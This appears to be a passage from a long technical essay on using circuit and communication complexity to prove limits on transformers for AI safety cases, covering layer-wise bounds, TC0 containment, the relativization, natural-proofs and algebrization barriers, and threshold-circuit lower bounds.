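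| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 29% |

This is the average-case version of form A that a safety case would need. With 28,700 elements, a layer of this size can be right at most about 82% of the time. But the theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third, and it guarantees less if the facts follow a pattern, because Faye can then describe them in fewer bits. If everyone in the list were a doctor, for example, she would need only a few bits.

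The theorem's main weakness is that it covers only a single layer, while GPT-3 has 96. With two layers, the first can fetch g(x) and the second can look it up in the other list. Peng and colleagues say that the result does not hold for multiple layers. They also say that their method overestimates what a single layer can do. The proof allows Faye and Grace to encode their messages in any way, but a real layer can only add up weighted vectors, so it may fail with much shorter lists than the theorem requires.

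We could use the same argument to prove form A of the flaw-finding claim for one-layer networks. Some programs look up x in a table g, look up the result in a second table f, and overflow their memory if they find a 1 there. Faye now has one bit for each of the n entries, so she needs n bits. A single layer with GPT-3's dimensions must misclassify some program of this kind once the tables have more than 198,144 entries. But two layers can do both look-ups, and an attacker has little reason to care about programs with such tables.

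### More than one layer

The picture with three people doesn't work for deeper networks, because after the first layer the vectors for Grace's tokens may already contain information about f, and those for Faye's tokens may contain information about g.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first bound for several layers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. The proof relies on causal masking, used in most language models, which lets each token read only earlier tokens. The task is to apply L functions one after another. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, starting with the one needed last, and ends with the query. The first function in the prompt is also by far the longest. Because its tokens come before all the others, they cannot receive any information about which of its entries the answer will depend on.

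The proof goes through the network one layer at a time, showing at each layer that many versions of the early functions all send exactly the same information to the later tokens. After L layers, many versions of the longest function remain, and some of them require different answers. The network gives the same answer for all of them, so it must be wrong for some.

The theorem says that L layers fail whenever

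Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. With L + 1 layers, a network can do the task even if its width Hdp grows only as a power of log n. One more layer therefore makes an enormous difference on very long prompts.

Unfortunately, the bound weakens extremely fast with depth. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. With GPT-3's heads, Hdp is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608, so the prompt has to reach these lengths before the theorem applies:

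| Layers | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁸⁵ |
| 2 | about 10¹³⁵⁵ |
| 3 | about 10²¹⁶⁸³ |

Kurtulush (2026) did the same calculation for complete models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with 28 layers, the prompt would need about 10^(10³⁴) tokens for the theorem to apply. The observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The model already gets most maths problems wrong when it has to answer immediately, with prompts of at most a few thousand tokens, so the theorem doesn't explain these failures.

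Some of the gap probably comes from the method of proof. For one layer, Peng and colleagues' proof needs lists of only 14,350 facts on a similar task, whereas the general theorem needs 10⁸⁵ tokens. Better proofs might lower the numbers a lot, but the reduction would have to be enormous to matter for a model with dozens of layers.

The theorem also depends on masking. Chen and colleagues show that if every token can read every other token, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. They add that proving similar bounds for networks without masking would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. The theorem assumes a particular order for the functions in the prompt, so it does not cover a user who lists them in a more convenient order.

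Several papers from 2026 extend these results to other designs. Some newer models mix ordinary attention with *linear attention*, which needs less computation. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that on the task of composing L functions, even 2^(3L²) linear layers after each ordinary layer cannot make up for a missing ordinary layer. The prompts in this proof can again be astronomically long, up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens.

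Recurrent layers, which carry a running state from each token to the next, may help more. According to *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), adding them to a single attention layer weakens the known bound for composing two functions from order n log n to order √n. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem would then apply to a model with GPT-3's heads only above about 39 billion elements, instead of above 14,350. Nobody knows whether recurrent layers help that much or whether a better proof would restore the stronger bound.

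Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used the theorem by Chen and colleagues to find a task that shallow quantum circuits can do and small transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot (*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*). They note that almost all known methods for proving that a transformer must be wide rely on communication complexity. If a dangerous task does not require moving a lot of information between distant parts of the prompt, theorists have few other tools for proving that a small transformer cannot do it.

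### Fixed-depth transformers are in TC0

We can try to place all transformers of a certain kind inside a circuit class, instead of picking one task. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The usual proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and joins the circuits. The hardest part to replace is the average that soft attention computes over n tokens, but threshold gates can compute it in constant depth. If the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

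| Attention | Bits of precision | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with one token chosen | Any number | AC0 |
| Soft | Constant | AC0 |
| Soft | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

It is not obvious which of the last two rows describes a real model, because they differ in what happens as n grows without limit, and a real model's prompt length is limited. A 16-bit model has constant precision, which would put it in AC0, so it could not compute parity on long inputs. But theorists usually prefer to let the precision grow with log n, because with constant precision a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so 16 bits is close to log n for the longest prompts many models accept.

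Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the results for soft attention as essentially tight. If the vectors may grow polynomially with n, transformers with precision proportional to log n can compute everything in TC0 in a single forward pass, including sorting a list and multiplying or dividing long numbers.

The containment does rule out some tasks without relying on a conjecture. If a simple algorithm can write out a family of TC0 circuits, then logarithmic memory is enough to simulate them, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve a problem that provably needs more. One such problem is deciding which player can win from any position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size.

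Containment in TC0 rules out much less for the tasks in safety cases. No one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. Theorists only conjecture that following a chain of links whose length grows with the prompt lies outside it, so the containment does not prove the hidden-reasoning claim. Following a chain of any fixed length, such as ten links, is in TC0.

A more basic problem is that membership in TC0 concerns inputs of unlimited length, while every deployed model has a maximum prompt length. Any task restricted to prompts up to that length is in TC0, since a lookup table can solve it. Ruling out a task for a particular model therefore requires a bound with explicit numbers, like the one by Peng and colleagues, that takes effect at a prompt length the model accepts.

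### Matching a theorem to a model

Small technical assumptions can reverse a result. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that have ordinary floating-point arithmetic but no position encoding. Such a model can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of the token "a", but not whether it contains more a's than b's. With unlimited precision, it can compare the number of a's and b's but can't check for exactly five a's. The difference comes from rounding. In the common 16-bit format, for example, a running total that increases by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048.

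Someone reviewing a safety case that cites an impossibility theorem should therefore compare the following assumptions with the real model.

| Assumption | What to find out about the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention type | Whether attention is hard or soft, whether tokens can read later tokens, and whether any layers are linear or recurrent | A proof for hard attention may fail for soft attention, and a proof that needs masking may fail without it |
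| Precision | The number of bits in stored values and in the running sums inside attention | Hardware may keep sums at higher precision than the stored values, which lets a layer pass on more bits than p suggests |
| Position encoding | Whether the theorem allows any encoding or only a particular kind | Information about a token's position can make an impossible task possible |
| Width | The number of heads and the size of their outputs in the widest layer | Some models share parts of the computation between heads, and counting only the shared parts gives too small a width |
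| Depth | The number of layers, and whether the model reuses any of them in a loop | One extra layer can be enough to do the task |
| Input length | The longest prompt the deployed system accepts | The bound may begin only at lengths the model never sees |

Input length is often the quickest condition to check. Kurtulush lists Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as having 32 layers, each with 32 heads of dimension 128. At 16 bits of precision, the product of heads, dimension and precision (Hdp) is 2¹⁶. The bound by Chen and colleagues then applies only to inputs of at least 2^(2¹³²) tokens, so it doesn't cover this model, which accepts at most 2¹⁷.

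## Why circuit lower bounds stalled: three barriers

Nobody has proved that following arbitrarily long chains of links, or any other problem in P, lies outside TC0. A *lower bound* is a theorem that every circuit of some kind needs at least a certain number of gates for a task. Theorists have looked for lower bounds since the 1940s. When they got stuck, they also proved theorems, called *barriers*, about why their methods fail.

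### Most functions need enormous circuits

Claude Shannon showed in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that almost every function needs a huge circuit. His method was to count the functions and the circuits. For functions of 30 bits and gates that read two inputs each, the count goes like this:

1. The truth table of a function lists its output for each of the 2³⁰ inputs. That takes 1,074 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1,074 million functions.
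2. To describe a circuit with 36 million gates, write down which two signals each gate reads and which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. This takes about 53.2 bits per gate.
3. Numbering the gates in a different order doesn't change the circuit, which saves about 23.7 bits per gate.
4. The circuits therefore need only about 1,064 million bits, which is 10 million fewer than the functions need. At most one function in 2 to the power of 10 million has a circuit of this size.

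For n inputs, the count gives about 2ⁿ/n gates. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, compare this with Lupanov's 1965 theorem that circuits of about this size can compute every function when n is large. A random function therefore needs about as many gates as the hardest function.

Unfortunately, the count doesn't give a single example of a hard function. For explicit functions, meaning roughly those in NP, the proven bounds are tiny. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, give the history for circuits whose gates can compute any function of two bits:

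| Year | Gates that some explicit function of n bits provably needs (approximately) |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 2n |
| 1977 | 2.5n |
| 1984 | 3n |
| 2015 | 3.01n |
| 2021 | 3.1n |

With 30 inputs, the 3.1n lower bound is 93 gates, while almost every function needs 36 million. The recent proofs in this table restrict the inputs step by step and count how many gates become redundant each time. Li and Yang think it is hopeless to prove a bound beyond a constant times n this way, because the method involves analysing only small groups of neighbouring gates.

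### Oracles

Before the 1980s, the main way to separate complexity classes was *diagonalization*. The method is to list all the machines of some kind and construct a problem that each one gets wrong on at least one input. The proof of Turing's theorem about the halting problem is an example.

In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay proved that diagonalization is too weak to settle P versus NP. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), count this as the first barrier. The proof uses *oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that returns the value of some fixed function in a single step. Diagonalization runs machines without looking at how they work inside, so the proof stays valid if every machine gets the same oracle. Theorists say that such a proof *relativizes*. But the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle:

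- Suppose the oracle says which player can win from any given position in Hex. We can translate any problem that is solvable with a polynomial amount of memory into such a position, so P with this oracle contains all of these problems. NP with the oracle contains nothing more, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can try every proposed solution and work out the oracle's answers itself. P and NP are therefore equal.
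- Suppose the oracle returns 1 for at most one string of each length and 0 for all the others. The problem is to decide whether such a string of length n exists. Checking a proposed string takes one query, so the problem is in NP. Without a proposal, an algorithm can only guess. For n = 100, a billion queries cover less than one string in 10²¹. For a suitable choice of the strings, P and NP are different.

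A relativizing proof would work with both oracles, so it cannot show that P equals NP, which is false with the second oracle, or that they differ, which is false with the first.

### What worked in the 1980s

Razborov and Rudich recall in *Natural Proofs* (1999) that this result led people to study circuits instead of machines. A proof about circuits can examine individual gates, so in principle oracles don't obstruct it.

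Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that parity lies outside AC0 by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate that reads many bits will almost certainly get a 0, which fixes its output at 0. Johan Håstad improved the argument with his *switching lemma*, which shows that after the random fixing, one can almost always rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs. The new ANDs merge with the layer of ANDs above them, so the circuit loses a layer. After enough rounds, the circuit's output is constant even though some bits are still free. Parity depends on every free bit, so the circuit can't have computed it. For circuits of depth d on n input bits, Håstad's bound is 2 to the power of c·n^(1/(d−1)) gates, where c is a constant. According to *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026), this is still the best AC0 bound for any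 explicit function.

Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky used polynomials to prove limits on circuits that also contain gates that count modulo a prime. One case of Smolensky's theorem is that small constant-depth circuits can't compute parity even with gates that count modulo 3. If true is written as −1 and false as 1, the parity of n bits is the product x₁x₂…xₙ. Smolensky showed that every small circuit of this kind has the same output on most inputs as some low-degree polynomial with arithmetic modulo 3.

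Suppose a low-degree polynomial p agreed with parity on most inputs. Since xᵢ² = 1, we can use p to shorten long products. With five variables, for example, x₃x₄x₅ equals x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ times x₁x₂, so we can replace it by p times x₁x₂. On the inputs where p is correct, every function would then equal a polynomial whose degree is only slightly above n/2. But there are far fewer such polynomials than functions on those inputs, so p cannot exist.

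Neither method works for threshold circuits. The parity circuit described earlier has only n + 1 threshold gates and a depth of two, yet random fixing does not make parity constant and low-degree polynomials do not approximate it. Random fixing often fails even on a single threshold gate. If a gate outputs 1 when at least 5,000 of its 10,000 inputs are 1, and we fix 9,900 of them at random, the remaining 100 can still change the output about 68% of the time. For an AND gate of the same size, the chance is 2^(−9,900).

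Razborov also proved a bound for the clique problem in 1985. As strengthened by Alon and Boppana, it shows that circuits made only of AND and OR gates need exponential size to detect large cliques. Because clique is NP-complete, the same bound for circuits with NOT gates would prove that P and NP differ. But NOT gates can greatly reduce the size a circuit needs. Razborov showed that circuits without them need more than polynomial size for perfect matching (pairing up all the members of a group, using only permitted pairs), even though ordinary algorithms solve this problem quickly. Neural networks have negative weights, which can act as NOT gates, so the clique bound doesn't apply to them.

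In proving lower bounds for threshold circuits themselves, theorists got as far as depth two. Hajnal and colleagues found an explicit function that needs a depth-two circuit of exponential size if the weights are small. If the weights are arbitrary, the best depth-two bound that *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* reports is only about n^1.5 gates.

### Natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich found that each of these proofs uses a property that the hard function has and shows that no function with a small circuit has it. They call a proof *natural* if its property meets three conditions. Let N = 2ⁿ be the number of entries in the truth table.

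- *Usefulness*: no function with the property has a small circuit of the kind in question.
- *Largeness*: the property holds for a noticeable share of all functions, at least 1/Nᶜ for some constant c.
- *Constructivity*: given the truth table, an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in N.

The parity proof uses the property that a function never becomes constant when we fix all but m of its input bits. With 30 bits and m = 6, there are about 10 trillion ways to choose and fix 24 bits. An algorithm can check the 64 remaining table entries for each way in total time polynomial in N. In a random function, 64 given entries are all equal with a probability of about one in 9 × 10¹⁸, so across all 10 trillion cases, only about one function in a million lacks the property.

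Razborov and Rudich checked the known lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates, including the one by Hajnal and colleagues, and found that every proof was either natural or one they could make natural. Smolensky's proof took the most work, because nobody knows a fast way to check whether a low-degree polynomial approximates a given function. They replaced this property with one that an algorithm can check by computing the rank of a matrix. This result doesn't extend to the bounds for circuits without NOT gates, because nobody has a workable definition of a random function for such circuits.

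Largeness is hard to avoid. Suppose a proof gives every function a difficulty score. A single variable or its negation scores at most 1, and the AND or OR of two functions scores at most the sum of their scores. If some function f scores t, then at least a quarter of all functions score t/4 or more. To see this, pick a random function g and write

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f))

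where XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ. Each of the four parts (g, NOT g XOR f, NOT g, and g XOR f) is a random function when taken by itself. If fewer than a quarter of all functions scored t/4 or more, there would be some g for which all four parts scored less than t/4, and f would then score less than t.

### How a natural proof would break encryption

A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key and an input and returns a bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but to everyone else the outputs look like coin flips. Cryptographers use such functions to encrypt and authenticate messages. Suppose someone had a natural proof that some function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. An attacker could use it as follows:

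1. Once the key is fixed, the pseudorandom function has a small circuit. By usefulness, it does not have the property.
2. By largeness, a truly random function has the property with a probability of at least 1/Nᶜ.
3. The attacker gets a truth table and wants to know whether it is pseudorandom or truly random. By constructivity, the attacker can check for the property. If the table has it, the function can't be pseudorandom.
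4. The check takes time polynomial in 2ⁿ, but the attacker can keep n small by looking only at short inputs. If the key has 8,000 bits, there are 2^8,000 keys, but the table for 20-bit inputs has only about a million entries.
5. In general, the attacker can set n to kᵋ, where k is the length of the key and ε is as small as the attacker likes. The attack then takes time 2 to the power of a constant times kᵋ.

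Cryptographers believe that some pseudorandom functions take at least 2^(k^δ) time to break, for some fixed δ > 0. If they are right, there is no natural proof of this kind. Razborov and Rudich call natural proofs "almost self-defeating", because a natural proof that a problem is hard would also provide a fast algorithm for a problem we believe is hard.

The discrete logarithm problem is to find x from the remainder of gˣ after division by a prime. Razborov and Rudich prove, without assuming that secure pseudorandom functions exist, that no natural proof can show that this problem requires circuits of exponential size. If the problem is that hard, pseudorandom functions built from it are secure, and a natural proof would break them. If it isn't, the lower bound is false and has no proof.

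### Neural networks can compute pseudorandom functions

The same argument works for any circuit class that contains sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* (2004), proved that TC0 contains them if factoring large numbers is hard enough. They also gave an easier-to-describe version that relies on an assumption related to discrete logarithms.

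The key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. The function multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ for which the i-th input bit is 1, raises a fixed number g to the power of that product, and takes the remainder after division by a prime. With g = 2, the prime 23 and the key (3, 4, 5, 7), the input 101 gives the exponent 3 × 4 × 7 = 84, and 2⁸⁴ leaves a remainder of 13. For the input 111, the exponent is 420 and the remainder is 4. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and a final step can turn the result into random-looking bits.

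A constant-depth threshold circuit can do this because it can multiply a whole list of numbers at once, and the computation takes only two such multiplications of stored numbers. The first multiplies the selected entries of the key. The second computes the power of g by multiplying some of the stored values g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on.

So the natural-proofs barrier applies to neural networks. Fixed-depth transformers whose precision and vectors may grow with the prompt can compute everything in TC0, so with suitable weights they can compute a Naor–Reingold function in one forward pass. A natural proof that these transformers can't follow long chains of links at any polynomial width would yield an attack on factoring. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* reaches a similar conclusion for ReLU networks. If their weights have polynomially many bits, proving that an explicit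 yes-or-no function needs more than constant depth at polynomial width would also prove that the function is outside TC0.

The theorems about transformers by Peng and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't run into this barrier, because they rule out only networks that are narrow compared with the length of the prompt. The paper on ReLU networks avoids it in another way, by requiring the output to be an exact real number. Its function multiplies the square roots of selected primes. For n bits, a network of depth n + 1 and constant width can compute this exactly, but a network of depth d needs a width of roughly 2^(n/d), which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits and ten layers. The proof doesn't concern truth tables of 0s and 1s, so it isn't natural. But a small TC0 circuit can compute the same product to any polynomial number of bits, so the bound means little for real networks, which round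 their numbers.

Pseudorandom functions also limit what training can achieve. Naor and Reingold cite Leslie Valiant's observation that if a class of functions contains pseudorandom ones, no efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, even if it chooses the examples. A proof of form A therefore has to cover weights that make a network compute such a function, even though nobody could find those weights by training on the function's outputs.

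### Algebrization

In the early 1990s, researchers found a way past the oracle barrier called *arithmetization*, which replaces logic with arithmetic. x AND y becomes xy, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but we can also put in other numbers. Evaluating x + y − xy once, with both set to ½, gives ¾, the share of the four possible inputs for which x OR y is true, without evaluating each input separately.

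Researchers used arithmetization to prove that someone with limited time can question a powerful but untrusted prover to check the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The theorem is false relative to some oracles, so its proof does not relativize.

Diagonalization avoids the natural-proofs barrier. It relies on one particular function's ability to simulate a whole class of machines. Random functions can't do this, so the argument lacks largeness. Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf combined the two methods to prove that some problems in the class MA_EXP have no polynomial-size circuits. MA_EXP consists of problems for which a randomised algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. This lower bound avoids both barriers, and it raised the hope that the combination might settle P versus NP.

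Aaronson and Wigderson showed that arithmetization can't settle whether P equals NP. They give one of the two classes an oracle for a function A, and the other an oracle that can also evaluate a low-degree polynomial Ã, which agrees with A whenever the inputs are bits. The known non-relativizing theorems that use arithmetization remain true in this setting, a property they call *algebrizing*. But for some choices of A and Ã, every problem in NP with Ã is also in P with A, so an algebrizing proof can't show that P and NP differ. For other choices, NP with A contains a problem that is not in P with Ã, so an algebrizing proof can't show that they are equal either.

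To prove the second part, they needed a problem for which evaluating the polynomial doesn't help much, and found one using communication complexity. Suppose Alice has half of A's truth table and Bob has the other half. If Ã has degree one in each variable, its value at any point is a weighted sum of one number that Alice can work out and one that Bob can, so they can answer each query by exchanging a few bits. If a small number of queries sufficed, Alice and Bob could decide with little communication whether their tables have a 1 in the same place, which earlier theorems rule out.

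The barrier also applies to much weaker statements than P ≠ NP. No algebrizing proof can show that NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, contains a problem without polynomial-size circuits. Li and Yang noted in 2021 that nobody could prove even that NEXP contains a problem that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size (TC0) cannot solve.

### What the barriers leave open

A barrier rules out a family of methods, but the theorem may still be true and another method may prove it. Small changes to a method can matter. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that Razborov and Rudich's argument fails if we weaken the largeness condition slightly, and that useful properties meeting the weaker condition provably exist. Researchers have also continued to prove lower bounds. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my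 kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Theorists would like to know whether a problem is out of reach of all known techniques, but no barrier establishes that. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, ask whether we could conclude that known techniques are not enough if AI systems failed to solve a problem for ten years. They answer "probably not", since the systems might still miss connections between fields, or AI companies might stop working on mathematics.

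The natural-proofs barrier also depends on cryptographic assumptions that could be false. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda inferred this from the algorithms that the official guidance singles out.

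Such an attack would probably leave the barrier intact. The barrier needs only one family of pseudorandom functions in TC0 for which the computation needed for an attack grows fast enough with key length, and an attack on one key size may be little evidence of how fast it grows. Naor and Reingold's main alternative relies on factoring, not elliptic curves. Quantum attacks, such as the one on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November, don't affect the barrier either, because the test in a natural proof runs on an ordinary computer.

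Fast ordinary algorithms for both factoring and discrete logarithms would be more serious, since they would break both of Naor and Reingold's constructions, but cryptographers have other candidates in TC0 that rely on lattice problems. If those all failed too, a natural proof that some task lies outside TC0 would no longer contradict anything we believe, though we would still need to find such a proof.

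Relativization and algebrization would still be barriers, because they don't depend on cryptography. A weaker form of the natural-proofs barrier would also remain. Loff and colleagues consider natural proofs whose property an AC0 circuit can check, which include the proofs of most known AC0 lower bounds. They prove, without any assumption, that no such proof can give a bound above 2 to the power of n^(7/(d−5)) for circuits of depth d. For depth 20, the exponent of n in this limit is 7/15, compared with 1/19 in Håstad's bound. Their proof uses the switching lemma, which Håstad also used to prove his bound.

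## Lower bounds that got past the barriers, and how far they reach

Theorists have found a way around these barriers, but so far it has produced lower bounds only against weak circuits, and mostly for functions far harder than any a language model computes. Around 2010, Ryan Williams showed that one can prove a lower bound against a class of circuits by finding a slightly faster algorithm for analysing them.

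### From a faster algorithm to a lower bound

A circuit is *satisfiable* if it outputs 1 for at least one input. With n inputs, testing this by brute force takes 2ⁿ runs of the circuit. Suppose an algorithm for some class of circuits is faster than brute force by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. Williams proved that, under mild conditions on the class, NEXP then contains a problem that polynomial-size circuits of this class can't solve. The speed-up can be too small to be useful in practice. With 1,000 inputs, brute force takes about 10³⁰¹ runs, and an algorithm that is 10³⁰ times faster still takes the equivalent of about 10²⁷¹ runs.

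The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose polynomial-size circuits of the class can solve every problem in NEXP.
2. Take any problem for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in about 2ⁿ steps. Rewrite the check as a list of about 2ⁿ conditions that involve three bits of the solution each. A small circuit can work out the i-th condition from the number i.
3. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson had shown that under the assumption in step 1, some solution is very regular whenever there is a solution at all. A small circuit can output its j-th bit when given j.
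4. Instead of guessing all the bits of a solution, guess this small circuit. Combine it with the circuit from step 2 to get a circuit that reads i and outputs 1 if the guessed solution violates condition i.
5. The guess is correct exactly if the combined circuit is unsatisfiable. The fast algorithm can find this out in noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
6. Every problem whose solutions an algorithm can check in 2ⁿ steps would then have a faster check. That contradicts a theorem from the 1970s, which says that some problems need the full time.

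The theorem in step 6 relies on diagonalization, which avoids the natural-proofs barrier. The algorithm in step 5 has to examine the circuit's gates, so the proof doesn't have to relativize.

Williams applied the method to ACC0, which is AC0 with extra gates that count modulo some fixed number. Smolensky's polynomials work only if that number is a prime or a power of a prime. For gates that count modulo 6, nobody could rule out that small ACC0 circuits solve every problem in NEXP. Williams proved in 2011 that they don't, by finding a satisfiability algorithm that takes about 2^(n−n^δ) steps for some δ > 0. It uses an older theorem that one can rewrite any small ACC0 circuit in two layers: a layer of ANDs, and a single gate whose output depends only on how many of them are 1. The algorithm works like this:

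1. Fix n^δ of the inputs in every possible way, and join the resulting copies of the circuit with an OR. The new circuit is much larger but has only n − n^δ inputs.
2. Rewrite the new circuit in the two-layer form.
3. Evaluate it on all 2^(n−n^δ) inputs together. Because the two-layer form is so simple, this costs little more per input than writing down the answer.

ACC0 without threshold gates is a poor model of a neural network, and the hard function, which is in NEXP, isn't suited to a safety case either. Even checking a proposed solution to a NEXP problem can take exponential time, so a developer has no need to prove that a chatbot can't solve such problems.

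### Threshold circuits

Proving a similar theorem for TC0 by Williams's method requires a satisfiability algorithm for threshold circuits of constant depth and any polynomial size, and nobody has found one. Threshold circuits are not known to have the two-layer form, and the existing algorithms cover only special cases. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) mentions two such algorithms, one by Williams for ACC0 circuits with a single layer of threshold gates at the bottom, and one by Tamaki for depth-two threshold circuits with fewer than about n² gates.

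In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a much faster algorithm for satisfiability. Williams (2024), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, had noted that a deterministic algorithm refuting the strong form of the hypothesis would settle some circuit problems open for decades. But according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm works on formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, and its running time depends on the number of variables. The usual way to turn a circuit into such a formula is to add a variable for every gate. A threshold circuit with n inputs and n² gates then gives a formula with more than n² variables. On that formula the algorithm takes far longer than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, so it doesn't provide the speedup the method needs.

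The other AI-found results of autumn 2026 do not seem to have changed what can be proved about TC0. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release. One goes beyond the square-root exponent that Håstad's AC0 bound gives for depth-three circuits. None of the titles mentions TC0 or NC1.

The proven bounds for threshold circuits are therefore much weaker than "more than any polynomial". Many count *wires* (connections between gates, or from inputs to gates) because a threshold gate can have very many inputs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved bounds for parity in 1997. Kane and Williams improved the depth-two bound in 2016 for a different function, and Chen, Tal and Wang later improved the bound on gates. Nag's August 2026 paper has the strongest bound on wires.

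| Result | Depth | Lower bound, roughly | Hard function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks | any fixed d | n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, for a constant c > 1 | parity |
| Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks | 2 | n^1.5 wires | parity |
| Kane and Williams | 2 | n^2.5 wires | a function computable in linear time |
| Chen, Tal and Wang | 2 | n^(2.5−δ) gates, for any δ > 0 | a function in E^NP |
| Nag | 2 | n³ wires | a function in E^NP |

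E^NP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time if it has an oracle for NP.

Only the first row covers more than two layers, and its exponent falls towards 1 quickly as the depth grows. With c at about 2.41, the formula gives 1.002 wires per input for 131,072 inputs and depth 10, before any constant factor. Any circuit that computes parity needs at least one wire per input, because it has to read every input.

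### A small improvement would separate TC0 from NC1

Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that the bound for general depth is closer to a major result than it looks. Their argument works for certain problems that are as hard as any in NC1. In one of them, the input is a list of n shuffles of five cups, and the task is to work out their combined effect. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so TC0 differs from NC1 if and only if polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth can't solve it. The problem is also a natural test for the hidden-reasoning claim, since a person would follow the cups one shuffle at a time.

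Suppose a threshold circuit with depth 4 and n³ wires could do the task. We could then build a circuit with far fewer wires by working in rounds. In each round, we split the list into blocks, use a small copy of the original circuit on each block, and replace the block by a single shuffle with the same effect. As the list gets shorter, we can afford longer blocks:

| Round | Length of each block | Shuffles left | Wires used |
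|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^0.08 | n^0.92 | n^1.15 |
| 2 | n^0.11 | n^0.81 | n^1.15 |
| 3 | n^0.17 | n^0.64 | n^1.15 |
| 4 | n^0.26 | n^0.38 | n^1.15 |
| 5 | n^0.38 | 1 | n^1.15 |

The new circuit has depth 20 and about n^1.15 wires. So if someone proved that depth-20 circuits need at least n^1.16 wires for this task, no circuit with depth 4 and n³ wires could do it. The known bound also applies to this task, because parity is the special case in which each shuffle either swaps the same two cups or does nothing. But at depth 20, that bound is only about n^1.00000002 wires.

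Chen and Tell proved that TC0 and NC1 differ if, for every c > 1, the task needs n^(1+c^(−d)) wires at all large enough depths d. Impagliazzo and colleagues have a bound of this form, but only with c ≈ 2.41. This could be a sign that a separation is near, or it could explain why nobody has lowered the constant.

### What an unspecified constant hides

Nag's theorem has the form a safety case needs in one respect, because it is an average-case bound. If a depth-two threshold circuit has at most b·n³/log¹² n wires, it agrees with the hard function on barely more than half of all inputs, whatever its weights. But b is an unspecified positive constant, and the theorem holds only for sufficiently large n. The logarithmic factor also makes the bound much smaller. For n = 131,072, n³ is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ and log₂ n is 17, so log¹² n is about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ and the bound is about 4b wires.

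Most lower bounds in complexity theory have this problem, because they describe what happens as n grows without limit. Suppose we prove that circuits need at least b·n³ wires for some b > 0. No single circuit can contradict this, because b could be small enough to allow that circuit. A bound can rule out a real network only if somebody works out the constant and the smallest n for which it holds, as Peng and colleagues did for one attention layer.

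Many proofs would give an explicit constant if someone tracked it through every step. Theorists leave constants out because they rarely need them and because the resulting numbers tend to be unimpressive.

### VP ≠ VNP

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 concern *algebraic circuits*, whose gates add or multiply numbers instead of working on bits. The inputs to an algebraic circuit are variables, and it computes a polynomial in them.

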